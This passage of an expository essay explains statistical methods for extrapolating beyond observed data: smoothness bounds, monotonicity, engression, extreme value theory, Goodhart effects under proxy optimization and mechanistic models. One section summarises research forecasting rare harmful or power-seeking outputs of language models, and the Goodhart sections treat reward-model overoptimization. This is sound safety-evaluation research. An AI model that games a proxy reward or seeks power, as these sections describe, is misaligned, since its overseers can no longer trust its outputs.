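When only neonicotinoids were reduced, the standard method found a protective effect at every reduction up to 20%, and its results looked more precise as the reduction grew. But a 5% reduction already moves a quarter of the women outside the data. With L = 0.15, the new intervals excluded zero only for reductions smaller than 5%, where the effect was negligible. The apparent protection therefore depended on the fitted regression being right where there were no women to check it against.

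The intervals also include worthwhile benefits, so this does not show that cutting neonicotinoids is useless. The formal guarantee does not cover these intervals, because the researchers built the region from the same women they analysed. The version it does cover gave intervals 4 to 28 times wider. With either version, these data cannot support a confident claim about reducing neonicotinoids alone.

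### Taking the limits from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann avoid having to choose L. They assume that the curve is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, the slope at any number of hours lies between the smallest slope s and the largest slope S that occur within the data. For a point x above the tested range, the limits are

m(10) + s(x − 10) ≤ m(x) ≤ m(10) + S(x − 10).

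They also consider versions that limit higher derivatives, such as curvature, in the same way.

If the slope had varied between 0.5 and 1.5 points per hour in the trials, the average gain at 20 hours would lie between 15 and 25 points. In the actual trials the slope is 1 throughout, so s and S are both 1, and both limits equal 20. In world B this estimate is wrong by 32 points. Versions of the assumption for higher derivatives also give 20, because the data follow a straight line and the assumption then allows no curvature outside them.

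The assumption is much stronger than a Lipschitz condition with L = 1, which also permits slopes between −1 and 1 and so gives an interval of 0 to 20 points. The more regular the relationship is within the tested range, the narrower the interval outside it becomes, which is awkward for anyone worried about a regime change. Pfister and Bühlmann propose the width of the interval, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, as a score for how much extrapolation a prediction involves. For the school, the score is zero at 20 hours and would still be zero at 100.

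They tested the idea on two real datasets, predicting the leaf mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone from shell measurements. They divided each dataset into eight groups by crown area or shell length, and predicted each group from the other seven. Standard 80% prediction intervals contained too few of the true values in some groups. The adjusted intervals avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

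This is encouraging evidence for gradual biological relationships like these. But six of the eight groups lay between groups with data, so the method only had to interpolate. Only the two outermost groups tested whether it could go beyond the data in one direction, as the school needs to. Pfister and Bühlmann themselves say their condition cannot be checked.

### Analytic functions

Analyticity is a much stronger form of smoothness. A function is analytic if, around every point, it equals a power series (an infinite sum of the form a + bx + cx² + …). Polynomials, exponentials and sine waves are analytic. By the identity theorem, if two analytic functions on the real line agree on any interval, however short, they agree everywhere.

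Assuming that the true curve is analytic would seem to solve the school's problem. The assumption rules out World B, whose curve has a corner at 12 hours. If the true curve is analytic and equals x between 0 and 10 hours, it also equals x at 20 hours, so the school can identify the answer without choosing a formula in advance.

The catch is that the theorem requires exact values. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if we know an analytic function only to within some error, however small, its values outside the data have no limits at all. A simple example for the school is the curve

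x − 0.001 · (x/10)¹⁵.

This curve stays within a thousandth of a point of world A's up to 10 hours, but at 20 hours it gives −12.8 points. A higher power and a smaller coefficient would make the two curves agree even more closely within the trials and differ even more at 20 hours.

Limiting the extrapolation error also requires assuming that the function is bounded over some region of the plane of complex numbers x + iy, where i is the square root of −1. The region is in this plane because an analytic function extends from the real line into the plane around it until it meets a point where it breaks down. Trefethen shows that d correct digits in the data then determine αd digits at a point outside the data, where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the shape of the region. In a long narrow strip, getting three correct digits at a distance of about six times the strip's half-width requires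 about 45,000 correct digits in the data.

Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions*, work out the case of a function observed on the interval from −1 to 1, with an error of at most ε in each value. They assume that it is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse with foci at −1 and 1, whose half-length and half-height add up to ρ. Apart from constant and slowly varying factors, the best achievable error at a point x > 1 is

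ε^α(x), where α(x) = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ.

At the edge of the data α is 1, so the error is about as large as in the data. Farther out, α falls to 0 where the ellipse crosses the real line, at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, and beyond that point the assumption does not bound the error. A polynomial of suitable degree achieves this rate. No method can do better in general, because some functions stay below ε throughout the data and grow at this rate beyond it.

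Their example is 1/(1 + x²), which is a smooth hump on the real line but becomes infinite at x = i, because i² = −1. The largest possible ellipse therefore passes through i, so ρ is 1 + √2 and the limit is √2 (about 1.41). The function is still smooth at x = √2, with a value of 1/3. But other functions that are analytic in the same ellipse break down at that point, and imperfect data cannot rule them out.

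If we rescale the school's range of 0 to 10 hours to the interval from −1 to 1, the limit of 1.41 corresponds to about 12.1 hours, and 20 hours corresponds to 3. The table shows what would remain of six correct digits for a function with this ρ.

| Point | On the school's scale | α | Digits left of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 hours | 1 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 hours | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 11 hours | 0.29 | 1.8 |
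| 1.3 | 11.5 hours | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 12 hours | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Under the smoothness assumption, more data from inside the range can improve a forecast outside it. If the errors are random and independent, averaging N observations reduces them by a factor of √N, and Demanet and Townsend show that the forecast then approaches the true value anywhere short of the limit. The forecast improves slowly, because the number of observations has to grow exponentially with the degree of the polynomial. By their formula, one more correct digit takes about 100 times as many observations at the edge of the data, 10,000 times as many at 10.5 hours and 6 million times as many at 11. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, such as the error from an exam that consistently favours students who practise a lot.

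Extrapolation often works better in practice than these rates suggest. Trefethen notes that functions in applications usually break down only at isolated points, and that ratios of polynomials, which can imitate such points, often extend these functions well. But to make a forecast for 20 hours with Demanet and Townsend's method, the school would need an ellipse that reaches past 20 hours, so it would have to assume that the curve is well behaved over the range it wants to learn about.

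### World B with a rounded corner

The identity theorem excludes world B only because of its corner, and rounding the corner removes the objection. Replace fatigue Z by

Z = w · ln(1 + e^((x − 12)/w)),

where w is the width, in hours, over which the corner bends. This function is analytic. Well below 12 hours it is almost zero, and well above 12 it is almost x − 12. With w = 0.1, the average gain at 20 hours is still −12 points. At 10 hours fatigue lowers the average gain by 0.0000000008 points, and at fewer hours by even less. Throughout the trials, then, rounded world B differs from world A by less than one billionth of a point.

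The two curves are not identical, so a large enough trial could in principle tell them apart. The table shows how many students the school would need at 10 hours to decide between them with an error rate of about 2.3%.

| Width of the corner | Difference from world A at 10 hours | Students needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.51 points | about 62 |
| 0.5 hours | 0.036 points | about 12,000 |
| 0.2 hours | 0.00004 points | about 12 billion |
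| 0.1 hours | 0.0000000008 points | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |

With a width of 0.1 hours, the school would need nearly three billion times as many students as there are people on Earth. Assuming analyticity makes the question answerable in principle, but only with more data than anyone could obtain.

The first row offers more hope, because if fatigue sets in over an hour or more, the trials would already show a slight bend at 10 hours. A gradual onset is plausible for a school, because students differ in how much practice they can take, and averaging over them smooths out individual breaking points. But this helps only if the school has a reason from outside the trials to believe the onset is gradual.

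### Choosing and reporting L

A ceiling for L has to be based on knowledge of the untested hours. The school might find records of programmes in which similar students practised up to 30 hours, showing that average results never changed by more than 3 points per hour. Or it might work out the most harm an extra hour could do. If an extra hour only displaces an hour of other study, and that hour adds at most 2 points, the average cannot fall faster than 2 points per hour, so the lower limit at 20 hours is −10. In world B that reasoning would be wrong, because tired students also lose some of what they gained earlier. Anyone who proposes a ceiling should also check whether the average could jump. If long hours made some students miss lessons, and the school barred them from the exam after a fixed number of absences, the average might jump, and then no value of L would hold.

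The interval also depends on the scale used to measure practice. Suppose an analyst measured practice in doublings instead of hours. The steepest slope in the trials would be 6.9 points per doubling, at 10 hours, and 20 hours would be one doubling away. With that constant, the interval at 20 hours is 3 to 17 points. It excludes both world A and world B, though it seems to guarantee a gain. Merely by changing the units of the horizontal axis, the analyst has assumed that the largest possible effect of each further hour shrinks as practice increases. Khan and colleagues therefore advise using subject knowledge to choose the variables and the measure of distance. They also warn that with very many variables most points are far apart, which makes the intervals wide.

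Slopes inside the data are a useful starting point. Koo and colleagues take their 99th percentile and report results for a range of values around it. They call the result a benchmark rather than an estimate because it cannot verify what happens beyond the data. For the school, the benchmark is 1. Values of 1, 2 and 4 would give intervals at 20 hours of 0 to 20, −10 to 30 and −30 to 50 points, which shows how quickly the conclusion weakens as the value rises.

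Khan and colleagues also recommend reporting the value of L at which the conclusion changes. The analyst states what a policy must achieve, finds the largest L that still guarantees it, and asks whether the true curve could be steeper. In the Yahoo! data, someone might want to lower the cutoff to 0.3 only if the click rate would be at least 4.5%. The intervals guarantee this as long as L is at most 0.5, and people who know the site can debate whether that limit is realistic.

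This form of report suits the school because it narrows the dispute from the whole curve to one number, L. At x hours, the lower limit stays above zero as long as L is below 10/(x − 10). For 20 hours that threshold is 1, the smallest value of L that the trials allow, so the lower limit is not above zero for any allowed L. For 15 hours the threshold is 2, which world B exceeds. For 12 hours it is 5, and the school could reasonably consider a change of 5 points per hour too steep to be credible. The same calculation can therefore help the school decide how far to go in a next trial.

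## Assuming monotonicity, curvature or a tail shape

The smoothness intervals all depend on L, which cannot be estimated from the trials. The school can get an interval without L because exam scores run from 0 to 100 points. If students would average 60 points without the programme, they can lose at most 60 points on average and gain at most 40, so the average gain at 20 hours lies between −60 and 40. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds or Manski bounds. World A's gain of 20 points and world B's of −12 both lie inside them.

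The bounds are more useful for a policy that keeps most people within the range of the data. Khan and colleagues estimate the outcome for those people as usual. For everyone else, they assume the lowest possible outcome to get the lower bound and the highest to get the upper bound. Suppose the school adds two hours to each student's current amount. Four fifths of the students stay at 10 hours or fewer and gain 6 points on average. The average change for the other fifth could be anywhere from −60 to 40 points, so the average change for all students lies between −7.2 and 12.8 points. The width of this interval, 20 points, is the 20% of students outside the data multiplied by the 100-point range of marks.

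### Direction and curvature

The school might also assume that more practice never lowers results, which Manski calls monotone treatment response. The average gain at 20 hours is then at least the 10 points that students gain at 10 hours. The assumption sets no upper limit, since the curve can rise arbitrarily steeply. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) note in *Engression* that two monotone curves can agree on all the data and differ by any amount immediately beyond it.

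Diminishing returns, or concavity, means that each extra hour adds no more than the hour before it. The last hours in the trials added 1 point each, so ten more hours can add at most 10 points, and the gain at 20 hours is at most 20 points. This assumption sets no lower limit, because later hours may reduce the gain by any amount.

| Assumption | Lowest average gain at 20 hours | Highest | Allows world B's −12? |
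|---|---|---|---|
| Marks from 0 to 100 | −60 | 40 | yes |
| More never hurts | 10 | no limit | no |
| Diminishing returns | no limit | 20 | yes |
| More never hurts, diminishing returns | 10 | 20 | no |
| More never hurts, L = 3 | 10 | 40 | no |
| Diminishing returns, L = 3 | −20 | 20 | yes |

World B satisfies diminishing returns, because its slope falls from 1 to −3 at 12 hours and never rises. It violates only monotonicity. Every row that guarantees at least the tested programme's 10 points includes the assumption "more never hurts", which is what the school wanted to find out. Likewise, anyone who assumes that a goal never falls as its proxy rises has assumed that the feared reversal does not happen.

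Concavity is less convenient but easier to believe, and the upper limit it gives can be enough for a decision. If the longer programme were worth its cost only with a gain of at least 25 points, the school could reject it without knowing whether A or B is true. The school can calculate the limit from the averages at just two tested values. With 1,000 students at 5 hours and 1,000 at 10, the limit of 20 points has a margin of error of about ±0.2. The limit fails if returns increase somewhere, for example if a technique starts to work only after 15 hours of weekly practice.

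Monotonicity sometimes has support from outside the data. If the school offers 20 hours but students may stop whenever they like, offering more hours does no harm as long as students judge correctly when to stop. Under a compulsory timetable, students can't stop, so extra hours could harm them. Khan and colleagues mention medical risk scores, where patients with higher scores plausibly do worse on average. That seems reasonable, since doctors design the scores to rank patients this way.

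Monotonicity is a poor assumption wherever a high dose can set off a second process that works against the first. The antidepressant nortriptyline is a well-documented case. Patients tend to improve most when its blood concentration is between roughly 50 and 150 nanograms per millilitre, and they respond less well above or below that range. A study that stopped at 100 would not have shown the weaker response at high concentrations.

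### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen found a way to make monotonicity more informative, by adding an assumption about where the noise enters. In worlds A and B it enters last, so y = g(x) + noise for some curve g. In their model it enters before the curve acts:

y = g(x + η).

Suppose students practise at home or skip sessions, so that a student assigned x hours practises x + η hours, where η lies between −3 and 3. Some students assigned 10 hours then practise 13. Their exam results are data about 13 hours, although the school does not know which students they are.

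Monotonicity lets the school infer how long students practised from the rank of their gains. Suppose each hour after the twelfth adds only half a point. Among students with 5 assigned hours, gains run from 2 to 8 points, which shows that η runs from −3 to 3. Among students with 10 assigned hours, the highest gain is 12.5 points instead of 13. Since more practice always gives a better result, that gain must belong to a student with the highest η, who practised 13 hours. So g(13) is 12.5, and the school can match gains to hours at every other rank in the same way.

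Ordinary regression estimates only the average or the median and discards this information. Engression, their method, trains a neural network to take x and some random numbers and produce simulated outcomes with the right scatter. Training minimizes

(average distance between real and simulated outcomes) − ½ (average distance between two simulated outcomes for the same x).

Without the second term, the network would produce the same typical value every time.

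The theorem behind the method requires that η has the same symmetric distribution at every x, that g is smooth and strictly monotone at least near the edge of the data, and that the model is otherwise correct. Unlimited data then identify g up to the largest tested x plus the largest η, so more noise extends the range. In the school's case the range ends at 13 hours, and extending it to 20 would require some students to practise 10 hours more than the school assigned.

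In Shen and Meinshausen's simulations, the data stopped at x = 2 and the noise added about 2 more. The estimated medians stayed close to the truth up to about 4, while ordinary neural networks scattered widely as soon as they left the data. The researchers also ran 590 tests on real datasets, each time training on one side of a cutoff and predicting the other. Engression's error exceeded that of the best method by more than 30% in 12% of the tests, compared with 34% for a straight line and 22% and 41% for two kinds of neural-network regression. This is good evidence that engression is a sensible default. But the straight line often came second, which suggests that few of these relationships broke sharply at the cutoff. (Pathak, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *ANGLE*, have since extended the method to angles such as wind direction.)

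The school's trials cannot test whether the noise enters before or after the curve, because the two are the same on a straight line, so this too has to be assumed. A student with 10 assigned hours who gains 13 points may have practised 13 hours or may have been lucky in the exam. In world B the student was lucky, but engression would treat the result as evidence about 13 hours and predict a gain of 13 points there, when the true average is 9. Shen and Meinshausen show for a simple quadratic example that their method settles on a straight line if the noise enters after the curve. They regard this as a useful fallback, and it often will be, but the straight line fails in world B.

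### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory also uses the scatter of the data, but to forecast values rarer than any in the sample. It assumes that the same process keeps producing the data.

The central theorem of extreme value theory is that if the rescaled maximum of m independent draws settles into a limiting distribution as m grows, that distribution is one of three types (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*). Light-tailed distributions such as the normal lead to the Gumbel type, heavy-tailed ones such as power laws to the Fréchet type, and distributions with a fixed upper bound to the Weibull type.

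For forecasting, statisticians usually work with the matching formula for the tail. Among values above a high threshold, the share that exceed it by more than t is roughly

(1 + ξt/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law and a negative ξ gives an upper limit. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−t/σ). The analyst picks the σ and ξ that make the observed exceedances most probable. For power laws there is a shortcut, the Hill estimator, which takes the k highest values, divides each by the next value below them, and averages the logarithms.

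The forecast is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose 100 of 10,000 observations exceed the threshold and the estimate of ξ is 0, with a standard error of about 0.1. Values from −0.2 to 0.2 are then plausible. With σ fixed, the level that one observation in a million exceeds lies 4.2σ above the threshold if ξ is −0.2, 9.2σ if ξ is 0, and 26.5σ if ξ is 0.2.

All three figures assume that the formula holds at the threshold and beyond it. The theorem describes a limit and does not establish how far out the formula becomes accurate. Yano and colleagues note that convergence is slow for normal distributions. The sample can also miss a second process that produces much larger values but occurs too rarely to appear, in which case the fitted tail describes only the first process.

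*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for best-of-n. If two cases differ only in the average true reward of the top fraction δ of answers, the average result of best-of-n differs between them by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. It concludes that no finite set of answers can guarantee that the curve keeps rising once n exceeds the size of the set.

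### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Tail extrapolation can still be useful. Developers test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and the public then sends it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the small test to predict how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be.

Their starting point is that a refusal does not make a query safe. If someone sends the same query many times, the model may occasionally give a harmful answer, so each query has a probability p of producing one. The researchers convert p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p, and assume that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above ψ is then a straight line,

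log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b,

for high enough ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring test queries and extend the line.

In the main experiment, the queries asked for instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the rest must have been off by more than three powers of ten on average. A lognormal model fitted to all the test queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

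The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer across up to 500,000 queries, with one reply to each. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, about half the error of the lognormal model. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions, they forecast the highest probability of a misaligned choice, such as seeking power. Those forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.

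These forecasts are useful to a developer who would otherwise see no failures and conclude that there are none. But the researchers drew the test queries and the larger sets from the same source, and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but that is also an assumption. The method also needs data on milder cases. If the queries that cause failures are of a kind missing from the test, the ten highest scores contain no information about them.

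### The tails of the goal and the error

Tail shapes also affect what happens when someone optimizes a proxy hard. If the proxy is the goal plus an error, a very high proxy score requires a high goal value, a large error or some of both. Strong selection favours whichever is more likely to take extreme values.

A small calculation shows the three possibilities. In it, half the answers are good and half are bad. Good answers score 1 and bad ones score 0, plus a random error drawn from the same distribution for both. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is good, for normal errors with standard deviation 1, Laplace errors (whose tails fall exponentially) with scale 1, and Student-t errors (whose tails follow a power law) with 3 degrees of freedom.

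| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 73% | 53% |

With normal errors, more selection keeps raising the average true reward. With Laplace errors the gains stop, and with Student-t errors they eventually disappear. Gui and colleagues prove that the same three patterns hold for any bounded goal whose error is independent of it. In the heavy-tailed case, the average true reward returns to that of a random draw but does not end below it.

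For selection above a threshold, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results without requiring a bounded goal. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average goal falls back to its starting level as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal rises without limit. (They also show that a common penalty on moving away from the original model can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.)

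Correlation in the moderate range is a poor guide to which case applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error. Among the options with the highest proxy values, the correlation between proxy and goal turns negative. As a rule of thumb, they suggest selecting at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation. That share is about half for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also follows a power law and has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation among the top options approaches 1.

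### When the error depends on the goal

All of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, and without that assumption even normal errors can be harmful. Yano and colleagues consider scores that are normally distributed among correct answers and among incorrect ones. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers vary more, best-of-n improves at first and then almost always picks an incorrect answer. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

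n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, the crossover comes at about 260 answers. It comes at about 3,000 if their standard deviation is 1.25, and at about 270,000 if it is 1.2. The formula is only a rough approximation, but it shows that a small difference in spread can move the crossover a thousandfold.

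Checking the average and spread of the errors is not enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, yet strong selection drives the average goal towards minus infinity because the error's tails are slightly heavier where the goal is worse.

A lighter error tail can make the goal fall faster under selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, give an example in which large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the proxy threshold m rises, the average goal shrinks towards its minimum of zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter error tail. But if goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising under selection, even though its correlation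 with the proxy among the selected options falls to zero. They call this benign Goodhart.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue from such results that nobody can locate a general-purpose AI system's breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. The first claim is right if the only evidence comes from weak optimization. Their further claim that the harmful case is plausibly the default is harder to support, because it depends on tails that researchers have only begun to measure.

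The measurements so far are fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One reward model's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 answers from a language model, but the evidence from its scores on random strings of text was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the researchers expect that real errors are not independent of the goal.

Gui and colleagues measured correctness directly. In one experiment with mathematics problems, they gave four reward models both the question and the answer, and found no statistically clear decline in correctness for n up to 256. When they hid the question from one of the models, correctness peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. In public data with 32 answers per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

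They also propose a test that needs no assumption about the tail. Since best-of-n uses only the ranking, one can label the top-ranked answers and compare their average true reward with the average for all answers. If the top answers are worse, n is too high. In their data, this comparison reliably predicted where capping n would help on held-out answers. But the test covers only the ranks in the sample. With 32 answers per prompt, the top rank represents the top 3% of answers, while best-of-1,000 usually picks from the top 0.1%.

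## Using knowledge of the mechanism

The practice trials can't show what fatigue does to exam results, because nobody in them was tired. Other studies can. Suppose a sports club has records of athletes who train for up to 25 hours a week, and they show that fatigue begins at 12 hours and then grows by one unit per hour. Suppose also that a sleep laboratory tires students by waking them at night, and finds that each unit of fatigue lowers their exam results by 4 points. Neither study has anything to do with the school's programme. Combined with the one point per hour from the trials, they give an average gain at 20 hours of

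1 × 20 − 4 × (20 − 12) = −12 points.

In world A the laboratory would have found no loss, and the same calculation would give 20 points.

A model of this kind is mechanistic, meaning that it describes the parts and processes by which practice affects results. Some of its numbers are estimated from data inside the tested range, but its form is based on evidence from elsewhere.

The forecast includes the uncertainty of every study behind it. If the onset of fatigue has a standard error of 1 hour and the loss per unit a standard error of 0.5 points, the 95% interval at 20 hours runs from about −23 to −1. More students in the practice trials would hardly narrow it, but better fatigue studies would. The interval also leaves out some doubts that are harder to quantify. Tiredness from practice may not harm results the way broken sleep does, students may not tire at the same point as athletes, and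 something else may change between 10 and 20 hours.

### Form from elsewhere, numbers from inside

Dosing the epilepsy drug phenytoin is a real case where a mechanism forecasts a steep change outside the data. Liver enzymes remove the drug, and they have a maximum speed. Biochemists worked out the formula for this from laboratory experiments with other substances. Let V be the most that the enzymes can remove in a day, and K the blood concentration at which they work at half that speed. The concentration C settles where the daily dose D equals the daily removal:

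D = VC / (K + C), which gives C = KD / (V − D).

Suppose a patient's concentration settles at 2.67 mg per litre on 200 mg a day and at 6 mg per litre on 300 mg a day. These two measurements give V = 500 mg a day and K = 4 mg per litre, which are typical values.

| Daily dose | Straight line through the two measurements | Enzyme model |
|---|---|---|
| 400 mg | 9.3 mg per litre | 16 mg per litre |
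| 450 mg | 11 | 36 |
| 500 mg | 12.7 | never settles |

Doctors usually aim for 10 to 20 mg per litre. The straight line makes 450 mg look like a good dose, but the enzyme model shows it would be toxic.

Even so, the right form doesn't make the forecast precise. If the laboratory had measured 6.3 instead of 6 on the higher dose, an error of 5%, the forecast for 450 mg would be 69 instead of 36. Rowan notes the same problem with physical equations, where a small error in a constant can produce an error that grows without limit as the inputs become more extreme, even if every term is correct.

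To examine how much of an equation's form people must supply and how much a program can learn, Rowan compared four methods on simulated data from an equation that describes how a mixture separates into two substances. The first method started with the equation and had to find only its two constants. The second chose from a list of nine candidate terms. Both stayed accurate outside the training region. The third replaced the equation's terms with a neural network, and the fourth used a network to predict outputs directly from inputs. Both fitted the training data but quickly became inaccurate outside that region. The second method succeeded because Rowan had put the right terms on the list. A scientist studying a real system has to get the list from prior knowledge, and data from inside the training region may not reveal that a term is missing.

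### Combining a trial with outside knowledge

Often the data cover most of the people or values in question but not all of them. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate*, developed a method for such cases. They want to know a treatment's average effect in a target population, and they have a trial that excluded part of it. The method starts from an identity:

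overall effect = (effect inside × share inside) + (effect outside × share outside),

where "inside" refers to people of a kind that the trial could include. The two shares can be counted directly.

The researchers use a statistical model to estimate the treatment's effect on people inside the range the trial covered. They weight the trial's participants to resemble the target population, fit a regression, and predict each target person's outcome with and without the treatment. The average difference is their estimate.

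For the people outside, they substitute what they call a mathematical model, built from other sources such as studies of how the body processes a drug, animal experiments or expert judgement. They assume that the true effect lies somewhere within a range the model allows, since it would be unreasonable to assume that the model is exactly right.

There are two ways to combine the uncertainties. If the outside sources give only limits, one calculates the overall effect at each limit and reports the range between the results, widened at both ends for sampling error. If the sources are good enough to say which values are more plausible, one draws the statistical model's parameters from their estimated distribution and the mathematical model's parameters from theirs, resamples the target population, and calculates the overall effect. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of effects,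 and its middle 95% is the interval.

Zivich and colleagues give an example involving CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. ACTG 175, an American trial of the early 1990s, compared treatment with two HIV drugs to treatment with one. It admitted only patients whose CD4 count at screening was between 200 and 500 per cubic millimetre. Zivich and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect after 20 weeks among women with HIV in the United States, using 1,932 women in a large cohort study to represent them. The trial's 276 women had counts from 124 to 771 when measured again at the start of treatment, whereas counts in the cohort ranged from 0 to 1,972.

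| Starting CD4 count | Share of the cohort | Effect of the second drug on the CD4 count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 124 | 20% | −20 to 150 | outside studies |
| 124 to 771 | 71% | 78 | trial, reweighted |
| Above 771 | 9% | −20 to 100 | outside studies |

Drug studies of the time gave no reason to expect two drugs to do worse than one, so zero was a natural lower limit. The researchers lowered it to −20 to be cautious. Small studies of patients with low counts suggested the upper limit of 150. With these figures, the overall effect lies between

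0.71 × 78 − 0.29 × 20 ≈ 50 and 0.71 × 78 + 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 94.

Allowing for sampling error widens the range to 23–120, but the second drug still helps at every value in it. Extending the fitted regression to the whole cohort instead gave an effect of 51, with a 95% interval from −47 to 150, which is too wide to show whether the drug helps or harms.

Knowledge of the mechanism gives little more here than a lower bound on the effect outside, but the result doesn't need much more because 71% of the women are inside. The average effect among the women outside would have to be about −190 to cancel the estimated benefit inside, far below anything the drug studies suggested. The school's proposal puts every student outside the trials, so its forecast would depend entirely on the outside knowledge.

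Zivich and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when a trend changes beyond a trial's cutoff. When the trend continued unchanged, the 95% intervals from extrapolating the regression contained the true effect 95% of the time. When the benefit stopped growing at the cutoff and declined at very high CD4 counts, those intervals contained the true effect 7% of the time, while the synthesis intervals contained it about 95% of the time. But the researchers had constructed the outside information to be correct on average. The simulations therefore show that the method works well when the outside information is sound, and the researchers warn that wrong information can bias it.

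They also point out that extending a regression is a special case of their method, in which the mathematical model's correction is assumed to be exactly zero. A school that uses its straight line to predict 20 points is assuming that nothing that happens between 10 and 20 hours requires a correction. If it knows too little about fatigue to build a model, it also knows too little to make that assumption. When the researchers replaced the fixed zero with a wide range centred on zero in the simulations, the estimate was as biased as before, but the interval became about two and a half times as wide and again contained the true value 95% of the time.

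### Relations that survive a change of policy

Economists have argued about this since the mid-twentieth century, because governments want to know the effects of policies that nobody has tried. In 1953 Jacob Marschak used the example of a taxed firm to show when past data are enough. Suppose a firm pays a tax of 10 on each unit it sells. It tries different outputs q and finds that its profit is q(90 − q), which is highest at 45 units. As long as the tax stays at 10, the firm needs no theory to choose its output.

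If the tax rises to 30 for the first time, the old records point to the wrong output. But the firm knows how a tax enters its profit, since each unit now costs it another 20. The new profit is

q(90 − q) − 20q = q(70 − q),

which is highest at 35 units. The firm never had to work out its customers' demand or its production costs separately, because the tax changes neither. Marschak's lesson was that the amount of structure one must know depends on the decision. That is encouraging for anyone who has to extrapolate, because knowing one part of a mechanism may be enough.

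Robert Lucas explained in 1976 how such reasoning can go wrong when people adapt. Suppose unemployment is 5% minus half the amount by which inflation exceeds what people expect. For years inflation has varied at random between 0 and 4%, and people have expected 2%. In the data, each extra point of inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. A government that treats this as a fixed relationship might hold inflation at 4% permanently to get 4% unemployment. But once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%.

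This failure occurs inside the range of the data, because inflation had reached 4% before, but policy had never aimed to keep it there. Checking that a value lies on the support is therefore not enough if the policy changes how people respond to that value. Lucas concluded that forecasts of new policies need relations that stay fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. McCormick contrasts models built on such relations, called structural models, with reduced-form associations, which may be accurate without describing the mechanism.

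Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin tested a structural forecast in 2006. Mexico's PROGRESA programme paid poor families whose children attended school, and the government had introduced it in 320 randomly chosen villages while 186 others waited. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions without using any data on how families behaved once the payments began. Nobody in their data had received the subsidy, so it lay outside the range they observed, as 20 hours of practice does for the school.

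Knowing the mechanism made it possible to predict the effect of a school subsidy from data on families that received none. A child at school earns no wage, so the lost wage is part of the cost of schooling. Take a family with an income of 1,000 pesos whose child could earn 300. If the family is offered a subsidy of 100 for sending the child to school, it has 1,100 pesos if the child attends and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidized family with an income of 1,100 and a possible child wage of 200 faces the same two amounts. If only the money matters, the two families should make the same choice. Families of the second kind were already in the data. The model's predictions tracked the effects the experiment measured.

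This is good evidence that structural forecasts can work, but they depend on assumptions, in this case that parents treat a government payment the same way as a child's wage. That assumption could fail because PROGRESA paid mothers, who might spend money differently from fathers. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to design a payment schedule that should keep children in school longer at a similar cost. The experiment didn't test that schedule, but it made the forecast more credible.

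### Where a mechanism stops

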